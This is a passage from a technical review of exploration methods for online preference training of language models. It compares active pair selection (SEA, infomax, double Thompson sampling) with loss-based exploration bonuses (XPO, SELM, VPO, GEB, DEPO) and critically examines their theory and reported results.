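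Online training also requires fast software. Liu and colleagues found that generating and judging responses took most of the time, so they ran both in parallel on separate machines and sent the new weights to the machines generating responses after every training step. They suggest that generating responses with a model one update old would leave fewer processors idle. Human annotation would be much slower. Even at one day per batch of 128, the 50,000 comparisons would take more than a year.

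### Which parts of SEA helped

To find out what each part contributed, Liu and colleagues compared seven variants on the one-billion-parameter model with the DPO loss:

| Variant | Choice of pairs | What learns | Responses at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive | Policy | One from the policy |
| 2 | Active | Policy and ensemble | One from the policy |
| 3 (SEA) | Active | Both, with pseudo-labels | One from the policy |
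| 4 | Passive | Policy and ensemble | Best-of-N from the policy |
| 5 | Active | Policy and ensemble | Best-of-N from the policy |
| 6 | Active | Both, with pseudo-labels | Best-of-N from the policy |
| 7 | Active | Ensemble only | Best-of-N from the starting model |

Active selection performed better than passive exploration, and adding pseudo-labels to active selection improved performance further. The order was the same whether the policy wrote a single test response or the ensemble picked one from several.

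Variant 7 is similar to the 2024 Gemini Nano design. It differs from variant 5 only in that its language model is never updated, so comparing the two is the most direct test of updating. Variant 7 stopped improving once its ensemble had converged, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the limits of the fixed policy.

The benefit of pseudo-labels is harder to interpret because they also give the policy more training pairs per comparison. With 30% pseudo-labels, the policy trains on ten pairs for every seven that the rater judges. Variants 3 and 6 might have done better because of these extra pairs, or because their candidates suited the heads, as Liu and colleagues intended.

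A separate experiment compared the two rules for the second response with a third, which shows the pair that the ensemble is most uncertain about. Liu and colleagues scored each rule both on the responses it showed during training and on the final policy:

| Selection rule | Responses shown during training | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two Thompson draws (live product) | Best | Worst |
| Thompson draw and uncertain opponent (annotation) | Second | Best |
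| Most uncertain pair | Worst | Second |

Each of SEA's two rules did best on the goal it was designed for. This supports Liu and colleagues' objection that double Thompson sampling suits paid annotation poorly, at least for a small model on one summarisation task.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the live-product rule trained the policy less well because it shows two responses of similarly high quality, which produce small gradients. Noisy labels can't be the reason, since this rater always picks the response it scores higher. But similar quality alone doesn't make a DPO gradient small. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight of one half, however much the responses differ in quality. The gradients would be smaller if good responses also tended to be worded alike, because raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other would then nearly cancel. They report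 no measurement of this, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

### One round of the 2026 system

Asghari and colleagues used a larger policy and more varied prompts. They started with a Gemma model of about nine billion parameters, trained on example responses but not on preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, maths and science, plus 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on human choices. Unlike SEA's main rater, it sampled each winner according to the Bradley-Terry probability.

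Each round uses 64 prompts and works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. It draws every token from the five that it considers most likely, which keeps the responses varied.
2. The 100 heads of the reward model compute the choice probability for all 120 pairs of responses to a prompt. Infomax selects the pair whose probability varies most.
3. The rater picks a winner for each prompt, and the reward model learns from the 64 choices.
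4. The policy trains on the pair that the rater saw and on the responses that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16.
5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts and trains on pairs chosen by their scores. The rater sees none of these.

The policy trains on every pair from step 4 in both orders, and step 5 adds four ordered pairs per prompt. Each round therefore gives the policy 512 ordered pairs, although the rater has compared only 64. The reward model extends the rater's feedback to responses the rater never saw, as SEA's pseudo-labels do.

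In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative. Infomax selected the pair with the highest variance, "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which would have taught the reward model almost nothing. The heads used for these selections had not yet been trained on any comparisons, so infomax at first selects pairs based on differences in the embedding, and raters' choices affect its selections only later.

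### The collapse and the affirmative nudge

The policy learns from each ordered pair $(y, y')$ by this update, in which $y_\ell$ is the $\ell$-th token of $y$:

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \pi_{\bar\theta}(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})\, \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_{\bar\theta}(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})}{\pi_\theta(y_\ell \mid x, y_{<\ell})}$$

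In the first term, $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $y$ wins. If $p$ is 80%, the signal for $y$ is +0.3, and the update makes $y$ more likely. For the same pair in reverse order, the signal is −0.3, which makes $y'$ less likely. The rater's choice doesn't appear in the formula, so it affects the policy only through the reward model. One unlucky choice by the rater has less influence than it would in DPO, but any error in the reward model affects the policy directly.

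The second term pulls the policy towards an *anchor* with weights $\bar\theta$, a running average of the policy's own past weights:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\eta)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

Here $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average moves. The anchor follows the policy, unlike the fixed reference policy in ordinary RLHF, so it mainly limits how fast the policy can change rather than how far it can move in total.

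With this update alone, training eventually fails. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods improve for a number of batches and then collapse, with the win rate dropping sharply. A developer can go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but in their tests both remedies gave a worse policy than their own solution. They add a small positive constant $\epsilon$, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every signal:

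$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

With an illustrative $\epsilon = 0.05$, the two signals in the example become +0.35 and −0.25, so the policy moves towards the better response somewhat more strongly than away from the worse one. If the reward model predicts an even split, both signals are +0.05, and both responses become slightly more likely. The collapse no longer occurred in their runs, and they didn't have to lower the learning rate.

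Such a small constant may matter because the system's training pairs are not ordinary samples of the policy's text. The policy draws only from the five most likely tokens, and the learner then keeps either the most uncertain pair or the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With ordinary samples, adding a constant to every signal would make no difference on average, because the probabilities add up to one and the pushes towards the sampled responses cancel.

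*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that when a policy is trained on text whose distribution differs from its own, a constant that weakens the negative signals pulls the policy towards the distribution the samples came from. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that a similar constant amounts to adding some supervised training on the sampled responses. If the same applies to Asghari and colleagues' system, the nudge would keep the policy close to text that it has recently written and the reward model has recently scored. This is a conjecture, since neither paper analyses that system.

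The theory also doesn't guarantee that a small nudge is enough. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* finds that guaranteed stability generally requires a constant nudge large enough to cancel the most negative signal. In the 2026 system that signal is close to −0.5, so $\epsilon$ would have to be about 0.5, and the policy would no longer learn to avoid bad responses. The paper also argues that stabilising training this way risks hurting performance, whereas Asghari and colleagues got their best results with the nudge. The anchor may explain part of the difference, because it also restrains the policy.

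### Updating or exploration?

The full system needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Both win rates are against the starting policy on the 1,000 evaluation prompts. Unlike this measured tenfold saving, the thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project for a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

The full system needs fewer comparisons without generating more responses overall. According to the published description, it generates about 32 responses per comparison, or roughly 640,000 for 20,000 comparisons. Offline RLHF generates four responses per prompt, two for the rater and two to train the policy, or about 800,000 for 200,000 prompts.

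To separate the effects of updating and exploration, Asghari and colleagues plotted win-rate curves for four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Policy behind the rater's pairs | Pair shown to the rater | Pairs used to train the policy | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Two random responses | Random | No |
| Periodic | Retrained every 25,600 comparisons | Two random responses | Random | No |
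| Online | Updated every 64 comparisons | Two random responses of 16 | Pair shown, plus highest and lowest scores | Yes |
| Information-directed | Updated every 64 comparisons | Infomax pair of 16 | Pair shown, plus highest and lowest scores | Yes |

The other three algorithms did much better than offline RLHF as comparisons accumulated, and the information-directed version improved the most. The curves are plotted without numerical values, so we can't tell exactly how much of the tenfold saving came from updating and how much from exploration.

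The comparison between online and information-directed training has fewer confounding differences than the other comparison. Both versions update the policy in the same way and differ mainly in which pair of responses the rater sees. The information-directed version also has a larger head for its point estimate, but Asghari and colleagues found that such a head didn't help the other algorithms. The gain from information-directed training is therefore good evidence that exploration helps.

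The gap between offline and online training is harder to attribute to updating, because three things change at once. The online policy writes the responses that the rater sees, trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses instead of random pairs, and gets the nudge. A developer could make the last two changes with comparisons collected offline. Without a test of that combination, the gap may make the timing of the comparisons look more important than it is.

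Periodic RLHF collects its first 25,600 comparisons from the starting policy. Until then it is the same procedure as offline RLHF, so it can't show an advantage at the headline figure of 20,000 comparisons. It would still be the easiest version to run with human raters, since it needs new responses only about eight times over 200,000 comparisons. The full system needs more than 300 batches to reach 20,000 comparisons, which would take six years at the weekly deliveries Lambert describes.

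Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but wasn't competitive with their online algorithm. One possible reason is that without a reward model the policy can learn only from the 64 pairs that the rater has judged, not from the other responses it writes. Asghari and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the result covers only the variants they tried.

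### Infomax or double Thompson sampling?

The studies so far disagree about which pair to show:

| Study | Candidates for each prompt | What learned from the comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 from a fixed model | Reward model that picks the best of 100 responses | Double Thompson sampling overtook infomax |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 from an updated policy | Ensemble, and policy trained with DPO | Annotation rule beat the most uncertain pair, which beat double Thompson sampling |
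| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | One from each of 30 fixed models | Policy trained with DPO | Random pairs beat double Thompson sampling and infomax |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 from an updated policy | Reward model that trains the policy | Infomax beat random pairs |

Asghari, Dwaracherla and Van Roy worked on both Google DeepMind papers. The first paper favours double Thompson sampling, while the second uses infomax without reporting a test of double Thompson sampling or explaining the change. The second paper shows that infomax is better than choosing at random, but not that it is the best rule for this system.

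Liu and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence against infomax than it seems. Their "most uncertain pair" is the one whose difference in reward varies most across the heads, while infomax uses the variance of the choice probability. Suppose two heads predict reward differences of 5 and 9 for one pair of responses, and −1 and 1 for another. The first pair has the larger variance in reward difference, 4 against 1, but both heads give its better response more than a 99% chance of winning, so the rater's answer would teach the learner almost nothing. For the second pair, the predicted chances are 27% and 73%. Infomax would choose the second pair, and the "most uncertain pair" rule would choose the first. Liu and colleagues' annotation rule does use the choice probability, so its advantage may come partly from this difference rather than from the Thompson draw.

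Infomax might suit the 2026 system better than the 2024 one for several possible reasons, but no study here has tested them. One is that the reward model's task differed. In 2024 it only had to find the best of 100 responses, so comparisons between bad ones were largely wasted. The 2026 policy learns to avoid the lowest-scoring of 16 responses, so the reward model also had to identify the worst one, which made information about bad responses useful too.

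The quality of the variance estimates could matter as well. In 2024, infomax searched 4,950 pairs using an ensemble of ten heads. Picking the largest of thousands of noisy estimates tends to select pairs whose variance is overestimated by chance. The 2026 system searches only 120 pairs and has a hundred heads, so it should select such pairs less often.

Finally, updating the policy changes the candidate responses. As the policy improves, it should write fewer plainly bad responses, so infomax would waste fewer comparisons on pairs like D and E. With a frozen model, such responses keep appearing in the shortlist at the same rate. If this is the main reason, double Thompson sampling and SEA's annotation rule should have their largest advantage over infomax early in training, before the policy has improved.

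## Can exploration be added to the training loss instead?

Ensembles and shortlists add work to preference training. Other methods sample pairs of responses as usual and add a term to the loss, called an *exploration bonus*, that makes the policy more likely to write responses that raters have not yet judged. These methods need only two responses per prompt and no ensemble.

Three groups proposed bonuses of this kind for DPO in May 2024. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) introduced XPO, which has the most general theory of the three.

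### How online DPO can get stuck

Xie and colleagues begin with a proof that passive exploration can fail. In online DPO, the learner fits the policy to all the comparisons so far, draws two responses from it, and adds the rater's choice to the data. Their Proposition 2.1 uses a tiny problem with one prompt and two possible responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0.5, but the reference policy writes A only with probability

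$$\varepsilon = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big)$$

For $\beta = 0.01$, A appears about once in 268,000 responses. Until it does, every comparison has B on both sides. The two log-ratios in the DPO loss then cancel, so the loss is the same for every policy and its gradient is zero. The policy therefore doesn't change and keeps producing B.

The chance that a round includes A is at most $2\varepsilon$. Over $\tfrac12\exp(1/(8\beta))$ rounds, about 134,000 here, there is a 37% chance that A never appears. If A never appears, the policy's regularised reward (its reward minus the KL penalty) stays at least 1/8 below the best possible throughout.

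| $\beta$ | How often the reference policy writes A | Rounds covered by the proposition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 1 in 65 | 32 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

Lowering $\beta$ makes rare responses more worthwhile because it reduces the KL penalty for moving to them. It does not make A any rarer for a given model, but the example ties the rarity of A to $\beta$. A policy that always writes A therefore incurs the same penalty at every $\beta$, $\beta\log(1/\varepsilon) = 1/8$. A's reward is half a point higher, which outweighs this penalty. At $\beta = 0.01$, this holds for a response that occurs once in 268,000 samples, and at $\beta = 0.005$, for one that occurs once in 72 billion. With a small $\beta$, the best policy can thus depend on responses that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

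The proposition requires $\beta$ to be below about 0.087, while Xie and colleagues' experiment used 0.1. But $\beta$ matters only relative to the size of the rewards. If the rewards were 10 and 5 instead of 1 and 0.5, a $\beta$ of 0.1 would produce the same 134,000 rounds. Whether a real model is in this situation depends on its reward scale and on how rare its best responses are.

The example is also harder than most real training. It has no response between A and B, so the policy can't improve in steps the way it could in the earlier example of the three writing habits. With a shortlist of 100 candidates per round instead of two, A would turn up about fifty times sooner, but the wait would still grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrank.

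### Deriving XPO's bonus

XPO's bonus comes from the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels out of the DPO loss but has a meaning of its own. It is the *value* of the prompt, $V^*(x)$, the highest regularised reward that any policy can achieve on it. To see this, solve DPO's equation for that term, with $\pi^*$ as the best policy:

$$V^*(x) = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

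The right side is the reward minus the penalty for a single response. Its average over the best policy's responses is that policy's regularised reward. The equation gives the same number for every response, so one response is enough to calculate the value.

Although $\pi^*$ is unknown, the learner can put its current policy $\pi$ into the same formula to get the value that $\pi$ implies. For a response $\tilde y$ sampled from the reference policy, the true reward and the probability under the reference policy are fixed, so training can change only the term $-\beta\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)$. Lowering the current policy's probability for $\tilde y$ therefore raises the implied value.

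Suppose the reference policy writes response P 99% of the time and Q 1% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and P has a reward of 1. No rater has compared Q with P yet, so the following three policies fit the data equally well:

| Policy's probability of P | Implied reward of Q | Implied value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.46 | 1.07 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 1.23 |

An optimistic learner prefers the last policy because it implies the highest value. If the learner adopts it, Q will appear in most of the next responses, and raters can compare Q with P. If they prefer Q, the optimism was justified. If they prefer P, this policy's DPO loss rises, and training moves the policy back towards P.

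XPO implements this preference by adding one term to the DPO loss. After $t$ rounds, the learner chooses the policy that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;+\;t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the average DPO loss over the $t$ comparisons so far. The first term is the bonus, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. Xie and colleagues warn that if the current policy writes both, the algorithm can fail to explore when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

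The bonus lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, but it doesn't determine which other responses become more likely. In the example, Q was the only alternative, but a language model could also shift probability to nonsense, and the loss would not discourage this until raters had rejected some of that nonsense.

Xie and colleagues derive the bonus for text generated one token at a time. Each token then has its own value, and DPO training implicitly makes the values of successive tokens consistent with each other and with the reward. The derivation works only if each action has exactly one possible outcome. This holds for text generation, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, but not for many other reinforcement learning problems.

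### Coverability and the theorem

The reference policy has poor coverage in the example with A and B, so a guarantee that depended on its coverage would be very weak. XPO's guarantee depends instead on *coverability*, which for one prompt is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner can choose from, and $\mu$ is any distribution over responses. Coverability measures how well the best possible data-collecting distribution would cover every policy in the set. The learner doesn't have to know this distribution.

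With only two responses, $\mu$ can give each a probability of one half. No policy can then give a response more than twice the probability that $\mu$ gives it, so coverability is at most 2. The same ratio measured against the reference policy could be as large as 268,000. Coverability can also be large when there are many responses. It is 1,000 if $\Pi$ contains 1,000 policies that each always write a different response to the prompt.

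Theorem 3.1 bounds how far XPO's best policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the optimum. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in regularised reward is at most a constant times

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

where $T$ is the number of comparisons and $R_{\max}$ the range of the rewards. Apart from logarithms, halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the coverability takes twice as many. The bound grows exponentially with the reward range, as earlier bounds under the Bradley-Terry model did. But unlike the wait in Proposition 2.1, it has no factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$.

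The proof shows that an optimistic policy is already close to the best one if its implied rewards are accurate for the responses it now writes. If those rewards are wrong, the new comparisons contain evidence that the old ones lacked. Coverability limits how often the policy can move to responses so different from its past ones that the old comparisons don't help evaluate them.

The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is right and that $\Pi$ contains the best regularised policy. The constant $V_{\max}$ limits how far any policy can depart from the reference, since $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ can be at most $V_{\max}/\beta$. The weight $\alpha$ has to be chosen based on the coverability, which is unknown for a language model.

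The learner must also find the exact minimum of the loss in every round. The bonus makes this loss non-convex even for a simple family of policies, and Xie and colleagues expect the search to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, where exploration matters most. At the end, the learner returns the best policy it trained, because an optimistic policy may still favor a response that turns out to be bad.

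### XPO's own experiment

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with another model of the same size as the rater. They ran three rounds with a large batch of comparisons in each and trained a second model on the same schedule without the bonus. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks, and GSM8K contains school maths problems:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
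|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |

XPO started slightly behind and finished about two points ahead on both chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues caution that repeating a run with a different random seed can change these win rates by three or four points. Chance alone could therefore explain the final lead. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, DPO finished two points ahead.

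They also compared XPO with an existing model trained on the best and worst of eight responses instead of on just two responses. That model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2, at 31.7, and lower on Arena-Hard, at 23.1. XPO came close to that model with a quarter as many generated responses, but so did DPO, so the bonus explains little of that reduction.

The experiment also departed from the algorithm in the theorem. The current policy generated both responses, an arrangement that Xie and colleagues warn about. The bonus weight fell from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ and then to zero, so the last round was ordinary DPO. Switching the bonus off at the end makes practical sense because the bonus changes the policy the developer will eventually use. An ensemble can explore without this side effect.

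### SELM and VPO

The other two methods from May 2024 are SELM, from *Self-Exploring Language Models*, and VPO, from *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. Both start with a reward model and, among the reward functions that fit the comparisons, favour those under which some policy could do very well. They do this by subtracting a bonus proportional to $V^*(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward model's loss.

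This bonus has a loophole because adding 5 to the reward of every response raises the value by 5 without changing the best policy or the fit to the comparisons. A useful bonus has to measure the value against a baseline.

SELM uses the average reward of the reference policy's responses as the baseline. Substituting DPO's formula for the reward, the value minus this baseline is

$$V^*(x)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

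Since training can't change $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, this rewards the policy for lowering $\log\pi$ on the reference policy's responses, as XPO does. VPO instead requires the average reward over a *calibration distribution* to be zero. This gives the same formula with calibration responses in place of reference responses. In practice, the calibration responses are the ones that raters rejected.

| Method | Responses whose log-probability the bonus lowers | Guarantee |
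|---|---|---|
| XPO | Those of the reference policy or another chosen sampling policy | Bound for general policy classes, based on coverability |
| SELM | Those of the reference policy | No bound on the number of comparisons |
| VPO | Those of a calibration distribution, in practice rejected responses | Bound for linear rewards, exponential in the KL parameter |

The last column follows Xie and colleagues' 2024 description of competing methods. The three methods differ more in theory than in their training steps. Each adds a small push against certain responses, and VPO's push is in the same direction as the one DPO already applies to the losing response.

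### Can the bonus cancel itself out?

In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue that the theory behind such bonuses can fail to produce any exploration. They call a bonus optimistic if it favours a response more strongly the less often earlier policies generated it. Since the mixture of all earlier policies is hard to compute, they use the reference policy instead.

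They then take the bonus $\beta\log Z(x)$ and replace the reward in it with DPO's log-ratio:

$$\beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big) = \beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so the bonus is zero for every policy and training reduces to ordinary DPO. In the table with P and Q, this corresponds to shifting each policy's implied rewards until the value is zero in all three rows, so optimism gives the last row no advantage.

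For some other divergences, the bonus discourages exploration instead of vanishing. Under the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies in the KL formula, the bonus becomes the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference policy's responses. This is XPO's term with the opposite sign, and it is largest when the policy is identical to the reference. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide family of divergences.

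The algebra is correct, but under the ordinary KL penalty it applies only to a bonus without a baseline. SELM and VPO each fix a baseline, so their bonuses don't cancel. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the losses used in practice remain effective. They object that VPO's derivation requires rejected responses to have an average reward of zero, which need not be true. They also object that XPO's derivation works only with the KL penalty, but its theorem still holds in the setting it covers.

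Their proposed repair, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), adds a term to the reward inside the bonus to offset the pull towards the reference policy. Under the KL penalty, the result is simple. Apart from constants, the bonus to be maximised is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[u(y)\big]$$

where $u$ can be any function that falls as $\pi(y\mid x)$ rises, as long as it stays above 1. Li and colleagues tested $2-\pi$, $1/\pi$ and $1+\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$. The choice $1-\log\pi$ gives the bonus of XPO and SELM, so the repair includes the earlier methods rather than overturning them.

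The new choices have a practical difficulty because the probability of a whole response is extremely small. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$. The gradient of $2-\pi$ would be almost zero, while $1/\pi$ would be enormous. An implementation presumably has to rescale the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens, but the theorem is about $\pi$ itself and doesn't cover that step.

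Li and colleagues trained a Mistral and a Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. They repeated the comparison with DPO five times. These are the win rates against each starting model under the KL penalty, with standard deviations:

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.5 ± 1.3 | 72.9 ± 0.9 |
| GEB, $2-\pi$ | 80.6 ± 1.0 | 73.9 ± 1.1 |
| GEB, $1/\pi$ | 79.7 ± 1.1 | 74.4 ± 0.9 |
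| GEB, $1+\operatorname{arctanh}(1-\pi)$ | 79.6 ± 1.0 | 74.6 ± 1.0 |

GEB gained two to three points on Mistral and one to two on Llama 3. Across both models and three divergences, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO had a p-value below 0.05. But Li and colleagues tried several weights for the bonus and chose one based on performance. DPO has no such weight to tune, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. SELM, XPO and VPO appear only in the single-run results, where they finished within 1.5 points of DPO in either direction.

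The policies trained with GEB wrote more responses that were improbable under the reference policy, as intended, but their wording was hardly more varied. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB. GPT-4 rated the incoherence of the responses from 0 to 3, giving DPO 1.24 and the GEB variants between 1.08 and 1.32. This suggests that the bonus did not push the policy towards nonsense.

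The gains were larger where the good responses were rare by design. Li and colleagues removed the maths problems that their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the 12,000 that remained. A program that checks answers replaced the rater. Allowing 16 attempts per problem, the trained models solved these shares:

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
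|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8% | 57.8% | 23.2% |
| GEB (range of three variants) | 92.8–93.0% | 64.6–65.8% | 28.2–29.5% |

Proposition 2.1 predicts that passive exploration will do poorly on this kind of problem. The test also favours exploration, because only one of 16 solutions has to be right, which gives an advantage to a model that tries varied ones. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary chat, where users usually see one answer.

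### Taking account of past comparisons

A classical optimistic bonus, such as the one in Relative UCB, shrinks as the learner gathers evidence. The bonuses above instead penalize a response because the reference policy or another sampler wrote it, regardless of how many similar responses raters have judged. The DPO loss grows with the data, however, and can outweigh the bonus.

A count-based bonus makes this distinction by giving a response that has appeared $n$ times a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Long texts almost never repeat exactly, so the learner has to estimate a *pseudo-count* that includes similar responses. COPO, or count-based online preference optimization, does this with a small coin-flip network. Each time a response appears, it receives a random label of +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict the labels. For a response seen $n$ times, the best prediction is the average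 of its $n$ labels, which typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt n$, so a large output indicates an unfamiliar response.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the ellipsoid from linear dueling bandits. Its method, DEPO, averages a frozen language model's internal representation over the tokens of each response and compresses the result to 512 numbers, which keeps the matrix $M_t$ to a practical size of about 262,000 entries. The uncertainty about a pair is the ellipsoid's width times a scaling factor, $b_t = \gamma_t\,\|z\|_{M_t^{-1}}$, where $z$ is again the feature difference. If the two responses in every comparison differed in only one feature, the width for a feature would be roughly one over the square root of the number of comparisons that had tested it, so this measure of uncertainty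 generalises counting.

DEPO adds this uncertainty to the reward difference that the policy implies. The bonus to be maximised is an optimistic estimate of the chance that a response $y$ from the policy beats a response $y'$ from a sampling policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+b_t\right)\right]$$

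Computing this average would require generating new responses throughout training, so Zhang and colleagues use the stored responses $y'$ instead and drop the term for $y$. Their formula for this version has a plus sign in front of the log-ratio of $y'$, so maximising it would make already sampled responses more likely. This is probably a misprint, since the original bonus has a minus sign there. With a minus sign, training initially pushes down the probabilities of all stored responses, but slightly less strongly for those in uncertain pairs.

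However, the difference is very slight. The policy can't change $b_t$, so $b_t$ affects training only through the slope of the sigmoid, which it can change by a factor of at most $e^{b_t}$. The scaling factor sets $b_t$ to about 0.02 for a typical pair, so the uncertainty changes the gradient by at most 2%. Even for a pair ten times as uncertain, the limit is 22%. If the code follows the published formulas, DEPO should behave almost the same as it would without the uncertainty term.

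The improved regret bound that Zhang and colleagues claim is also never better than their general one, apart from constants and logarithms. Without further conditions, the exploration part of the bound grows as $d\sqrt T$ for $d$ features. If the comparisons always vary by at least $\gamma$ in every direction of the feature space, it becomes $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ plus a term that doesn't grow with $T$. But the theorem also assumes that $z$ has a length of at most 1, so the variation in all $d$ directions adds up to at most 1, and $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$. This makes $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ at least $d\sqrt T$.

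In the experiments, DEPO nevertheless scored highest on most benchmarks. Its closest relative among the baselines is POPO, a 2025 method that uses the same kind of bonus without the uncertainty term. All methods trained a Llama 3 model for three rounds, and a separate test trained a coding model with program tests in place of a rater:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Coding problems solved (easy, medium, hard) |
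|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 ± 0.6 | 72.5 ± 0.7 | 57.6%, 14.5%, 8.7% |
| POPO | 40.1 ± 0.7 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 58.2%, 15.0%, 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6 ± 0.6 | 74.1 ± 0.5 | 62.5%, 18.8%, 9.7% |

POPO already achieved most of DEPO's gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. DEPO's lead over POPO was larger on the coding problems, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much those results varied between runs. Since the uncertainty term should hardly affect training, the cause of DEPO's lead is unclear.

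Zhang and colleagues cite *effective dimension*, a measure of how evenly the data spread over the features, as evidence that DEPO collects more varied comparisons. They report that it was 81% of the maximum for DEPO and 73% for DPO. They also report that ten of the 512 directions accounted for 59% of the variation. Under their definitions, the 81% and 59% figures can't both be right, because the second implies an effective dimension of at most about 29, or 6% of the maximum.

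Two further tests show that the results depend on how the responses are sampled and, more strongly, on the weight of the bonus. Pairing a response from the previous policy with one from the original reference policy, which is close to the arrangement in XPO's theory, gave a win rate of 91.7% on AlpacaEval's prompts. Drawing both responses from the current policy gave 92.5%. DEPO won 92.8% of the time at the chosen bonus weight but only 89.6% at twice that weight, less than the 91.2% for DPO with no bonus.

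## Which prompts and pairs are worth labelling?

In most of the methods so far, the prompt comes from a user or a random draw, and the learner chooses only which responses to show. A developer who pays annotators usually has far more prompts than the budget can cover, so the learner can also choose which prompts to use. It can also search a pool of existing response pairs for those worth labelling, or decide whether to request a label for each pair as it arrives.

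A learner that chooses its prompts, rather than being given them, has to compare its uncertainty across different tasks, such as a maths problem and a poem. Its choices also affect which prompts the final model handles well, so the best choices depend on whether the developer grades that model by its average performance or by its performance on the worst prompt.

### When random prompts fail

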